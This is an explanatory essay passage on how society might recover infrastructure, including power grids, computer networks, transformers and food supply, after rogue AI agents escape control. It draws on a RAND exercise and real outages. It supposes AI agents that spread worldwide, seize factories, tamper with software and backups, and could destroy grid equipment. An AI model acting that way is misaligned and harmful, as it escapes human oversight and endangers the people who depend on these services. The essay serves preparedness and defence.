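*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how people handled this uncertainty in a role-play. RAND ran the two-hour, two-turn exercise four times in 2025, each time with ten to sixteen players acting as the US president's most senior security advisers.

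In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

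In the first turn, players could not decide how to treat China. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to treat it as an act of war and mobilise forces around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time.

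The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the cyberdefences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

They also wanted several things that the government did not have:

- a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly and trace where it came from
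- the ability to shut down particular machines, in cooperation with the companies that make and run them
- communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI
- a detailed response plan, written before the crisis.

In two of the exercises, players discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

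A role-play like this can show what experienced people would want to know and which tools they would ask for. The same gaps came up in group after group, so they are less likely to reflect one person's worries. But RAND wrote the AI's part, so the exercise isn't evidence of how a rogue AI would behave. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but they had already been told in the script that the AI was everywhere.

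The players were not typical decision-makers, since 33 of the 50 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations. The other 17 were current or former government officials. The exercise also ended before anyone had to restore a service, so it offers no evidence about how long recovery would take or whether the tools players asked for would work.

### Restarting a dead grid

Electricity would have to come back early, because water pumps, phones and fuel stations depend on it. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to run their own pumps, fans and controls, so they cannot restart a dead grid. A black start begins with the few that can start without it:

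1. Operators open circuit breakers to divide the grid into small areas, called islands.
2. They start a generator that needs no outside electricity. At a hydroelectric plant, for example, a battery or a small diesel engine can open the gates, and the water turns the turbines.
3. They send power along a line to a larger power station, which uses it to start up.
4. They reconnect customers in small blocks. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and a sudden jump in demand can shut the generators down again.
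5. They join the islands, after matching their voltage and the timing of their alternating current.

Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids after the whole mainland of both countries lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, in Europe's most severe blackout for more than 20 years. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators, published a preliminary timeline of the restoration. Ortiz Noval, in *Zero power on the grid. Now what?*, adds figures from e-distribución, which delivers electricity to 10.6 million of the Spanish customers who lost power.

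| Local time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | A line from France brings power back to the edge of Spain's grid |
| 13:04 | The connection with Morocco returns |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants have begun black starts |
| 14:00 | 1% of e-distribución's customers have power |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed, after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | The first line between Spain and Portugal returns |
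| About 22:00 | Half of e-distribución's customers have power |
| 00:22 | Portugal's high-voltage grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's high-voltage grid is complete |

Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's high-voltage grid, says 99.95% of demand was back by 7 a.m. At e-distribución, 99% of supply was back by 11 a.m.

Most of the delay came in the fourth step. Ortiz Noval explains that operators at first let e-distribución add only 25 or 50 megawatts at a time. Adding 50 megawatts raises demand by half on an island that supplies 100, but by only 1% on one that supplies 5,000. If a country needed 20,000 megawatts and its operators added 25 to each island every five minutes, one island would take about 67 hours to reach full supply, while eight islands together would take just over eight hours. According to Power Peak Digest, Spain had eight islands running by 3:30 p.m.

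During the recovery, the grid in southern Spain failed again, and operators there had to start from zero. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some generators meant for black starts (restarting a dead grid) failed to start, and that distribution companies and large users had trouble communicating. In their final report, investigators recommended testing black starts periodically, preferably every three years, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026).

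### When the control software cannot be trusted

Spanish and Portuguese operators could believe their screens. After an AI had run the grid, its successors might not be able to.

The US energy regulator, FERC (2017), studied part of this problem with the body that sets North American reliability standards. They asked eight organisations with major grid responsibilities how they would recover from a blackout without the software that collects readings from substations and sends commands back. All eight said they could still carry out their restoration plans. Their black-start generators did not need the software, and they would send staff to read the instruments and operate the equipment on site.

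They also expected the work to take longer, especially in the later stages, when people in many places have to coordinate. Control room operators would depend on voice links to learn what was happening in the field, and crews would need food, shelter and transport. Substations have batteries to keep their equipment working during a blackout, but the batteries could run out during a slow recovery. FERC therefore recommended longer-lasting backup power at important sites.

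During the recovery from the Iberian blackout, staff at e-distribución carried out about 25,500 operations, with almost 90 technicians in control centres and about 750 people in the field. If the field staff had worked in pairs and had to perform every operation on site, taking half an hour for each including travel, they would have needed about 34 hours of non-stop work.

FERC's study assumed that the software was missing, not that it was giving false information. The US defence research agency, DARPA (2021), set out to make black starts possible during a cyberattack. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) describes a week-long test with more than 100 people on Plum Island, New York. Grid operators had to restart two small utilities with a diesel generator and supply power to one important building while a team of attackers tried to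 stop them.

The defenders used physical measurements instead of the grid's digital signals to detect where electricity was flowing. Their phones used local networks with no internet connection. Even so, researchers spent a whole day chasing a suspected attack that turned out to be an ordinary irregularity in the grid. One utility lost power again on the sixth day, but the building had electricity by the end of the seventh.

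That success is weak evidence that operators could beat a hostile AI. The organisers adjusted the attacks to match the defenders' progress, so the operators were almost certain to finish just in time. The test does show that people can get information about a grid without trusting its computers, but also that suspicion slows them down. A utility that treats every odd reading as sabotage may leave its customers without power while its experts investigate ordinary faults.

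### Rebuilding clean computers

A utility could run by hand for a while, but eventually it would want its computers back. Engineers could not simply switch them on, because the AI might have altered the software. To rebuild a network they trust, they would:

1. find installation files made before the AI had access, on disks that it could not reach
2. erase each machine and reinstall its software on an isolated network
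3. rebuild the directory that records who may log in to what, because almost everything else relies on it
4. restore data from old backups, and check it for changes
5. connect the clean machines only to one another.

The shipping company Maersk had to do much of this in June 2017, when a malicious program called NotPetya spread through its network. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Meanwhile, employees handled cargo by hand, and volumes fell by only about 20%. The attack cost Maersk $250–300 million.

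Maersk's recovery from NotPetya nearly stalled because the company had almost lost its network directory. It had about 150 copies around the world, which updated one another automatically. According to a 2018 Wired article by Andy Greenberg, NotPetya wiped every copy except one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline before the attack. Staff carried its hard drive to England by way of Nigeria. Having many copies protected Maersk if a server broke, but only the power cut kept one out of NotPetya's reach.

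The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was an accident, and its cause was clear almost immediately. CrowdStrike, a security company, released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction. Someone had to restart them in safe mode and delete one file, often after finding a long key to unlock the disk. CrowdStrike said that 97% of the affected systems were working again by 25 July. Delta Air Lines, one of the slowest to recover, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

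Repairing all 8.5 million machines by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take more than 2 million hours, or about 266,000 eight-hour shifts. Yet these were fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers, and each needed only a small repair. If an AI had compromised most of a country's computers, engineers would have to choose a few thousand to rebuild first, such as those in hospitals, waterworks and grid control rooms.

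A hostile AI would also make it harder to find software that is safe to restore. Maersk knew the hour when the attack began, so it could trust older backups. If an AI had run a company's systems for three years, any backup from those years might contain its changes. The tools used to rebuild the systems could also be compromised. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into software, can secretly add a flaw to whatever it builds, including the next version of the compiler, even when the human-readable code contains no sign of it. The best protection is to store installation files and tools offline before handing over control, and to note the date.

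### Transformers and food

Heavy equipment takes much longer to replace than software, which can be copied in minutes. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, weigh up to 400 tons, and manufacturers usually build them to order. In June 2024 an advisory council to the US president reported waiting times of 80 to 210 weeks.

Red Eléctrica could power up every substation on Spain's high-voltage grid within 16 hours because the equipment was still usable. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, and the utility needed 27 days to repair it. Customers kept their power because operators rerouted electricity, which works only while most of the grid is undamaged.

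If an AI destroyed 50 large transformers in a country that had 20 spares and could obtain two new ones a month, the last replacement would arrive 15 months later, however well crews had rehearsed restarting the grid after a total blackout. Such damage is possible, since researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator in 2007 using only malicious commands. Besides preventing accidents, protective devices that the AI cannot reprogram could therefore shorten recovery from years to days.

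Modern farms depend on industry for fertiliser, pesticides, fuel and irrigation, so food production would fall while infrastructure was down. David Denkenberger, an engineer who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, studies how to feed everyone if industry stops working. In a 2024 study, Jessica Moersdorf, Denkenberger and colleagues estimated how a worldwide loss of infrastructure would affect yields of maize, rice, soybean and wheat. They estimated that yields would fall by 15–37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining supplies, and would be 35–48% below their original level once those ran out. Some heavily industrial farming regions could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose much less.

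These losses need not cause mass starvation, because people eat only part of what farmers grow. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes of grain, of which people eat 45, animals eat 35, and the other 20 go to fuel, seed and waste. If the harvest falls by 40%, the remaining 60 tonnes could still feed everyone, provided the country slaughtered many of its animals and stopped making fuel from grain. Denkenberger and colleagues have also proposed planting more land and fishing from ships converted to sail.

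Distribution may be harder than production. Grain in a farmer's silo will not help a city if lorries have no fuel and shops cannot take payments. The studies also estimate what people could do if they cooperated and knew the plan, but do not forecast whether they would. Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start preparing, because so much research already exists, but finds that no state has acted on it.

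### National emergency plans

Governments have prepared more for detecting and containing a dangerous AI than for recovering from one. In July 2025 RAND's Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. They recommended that developers agree on how to escalate a warning and hold regular training exercises. They also recommended that governments track computing resources, consider making companies report incidents, and protect employees who speak out. The recommendations are grouped under detection, escalation and containment, with no heading for recovery.

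China has gone further in its written plans. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September by a national standards committee set four levels of severity for incidents involving generative AI and divide the response into four phases, the last of which is "recovery and reconstruction".

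Under the guidelines, companies that provide AI services are supposed to assess their own response after an emergency. A company could fully comply without helping to restart a power grid. Zhang and colleagues say that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

*China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, February 2026) describes China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Australia had decided to handle AI incidents within its general crisis arrangements. The article warns that officials might then treat a rogue AI as an ordinary cyberattack and call in the wrong people. It recommends that emergency officials get to know AI developers and data centre operators in advance, settle who can authorise which measures, and rehearse an AI incident that spreads across several sectors.

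The United States has rehearsed parts of the problem. In 2024 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two table-top exercises with companies on AI security incidents, and used them to write a guide to sharing information. A national rehearsal of recovery would also have to include grid crews, hospitals and food distributors, and last long enough for their reserves to run low.

A plan should also cover who governs during the recovery and when their emergency powers end. Gruetzemacher argues that restoring infrastructure quickly is not enough if it concentrates power or leaves people unable to change course later. For example, a government might restore electricity sooner by giving one company control of the whole grid, but the country would then depend on that company much as it had on the AI.

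### Recovering without outside help

The strongest reason to doubt that society would recover is that in every one of these precedents, the rest of the world still worked. Spain got its first electricity from France, and Morocco reported sending 900 megawatts, according to the BBC's *How Spain powered back to life from unprecedented national blackout*. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) records that the rest of Europe's grid suffered no significant disturbance. Maersk could buy new computers and fly an employee where needed. The rest of Ukraine's grid was still running when crews closed their breakers by hand.

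A worldwide failure would remove this help, and repairs would depend on systems that had also failed. Factories need electricity to make the transformers that the grid uses to deliver it, and the crews restoring power need phone networks that themselves run on power. Gruetzemacher notes that such a collapse has never happened, because earlier supply chains were less fragile than today's.

*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) explains that Spain began its recovery with help from its neighbours, while Portugal began with its own black-start plants. So a country can restart its grid without outside electricity, but the first Portuguese plant took more than three and a half hours to succeed, and the recovery sped up once a line from Spain was working again. Portugal also had intact equipment, trustworthy software and a functioning government, which a country recovering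 from an AI's control of its infrastructure might lack.

A simple model shows how much outside help matters. Suppose a country has 64 regions, and each working region can restart one other region a week. If only one region works at the start, the number of working regions doubles every week and reaches 64 after six weeks. If food and medicine run out after four weeks, only 16 regions will be working by then. If four regions work at the start, all 64 will be working within the four weeks.

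A society can prepare some regions to help others recover. When mainland Spain lost power, the Balearic Islands lost their connection to it but kept their electricity on with local power stations. A region with its own generators, spare parts and trained crews could help its neighbours restore power, as France did for Spain, provided the same AI did not control that region too.
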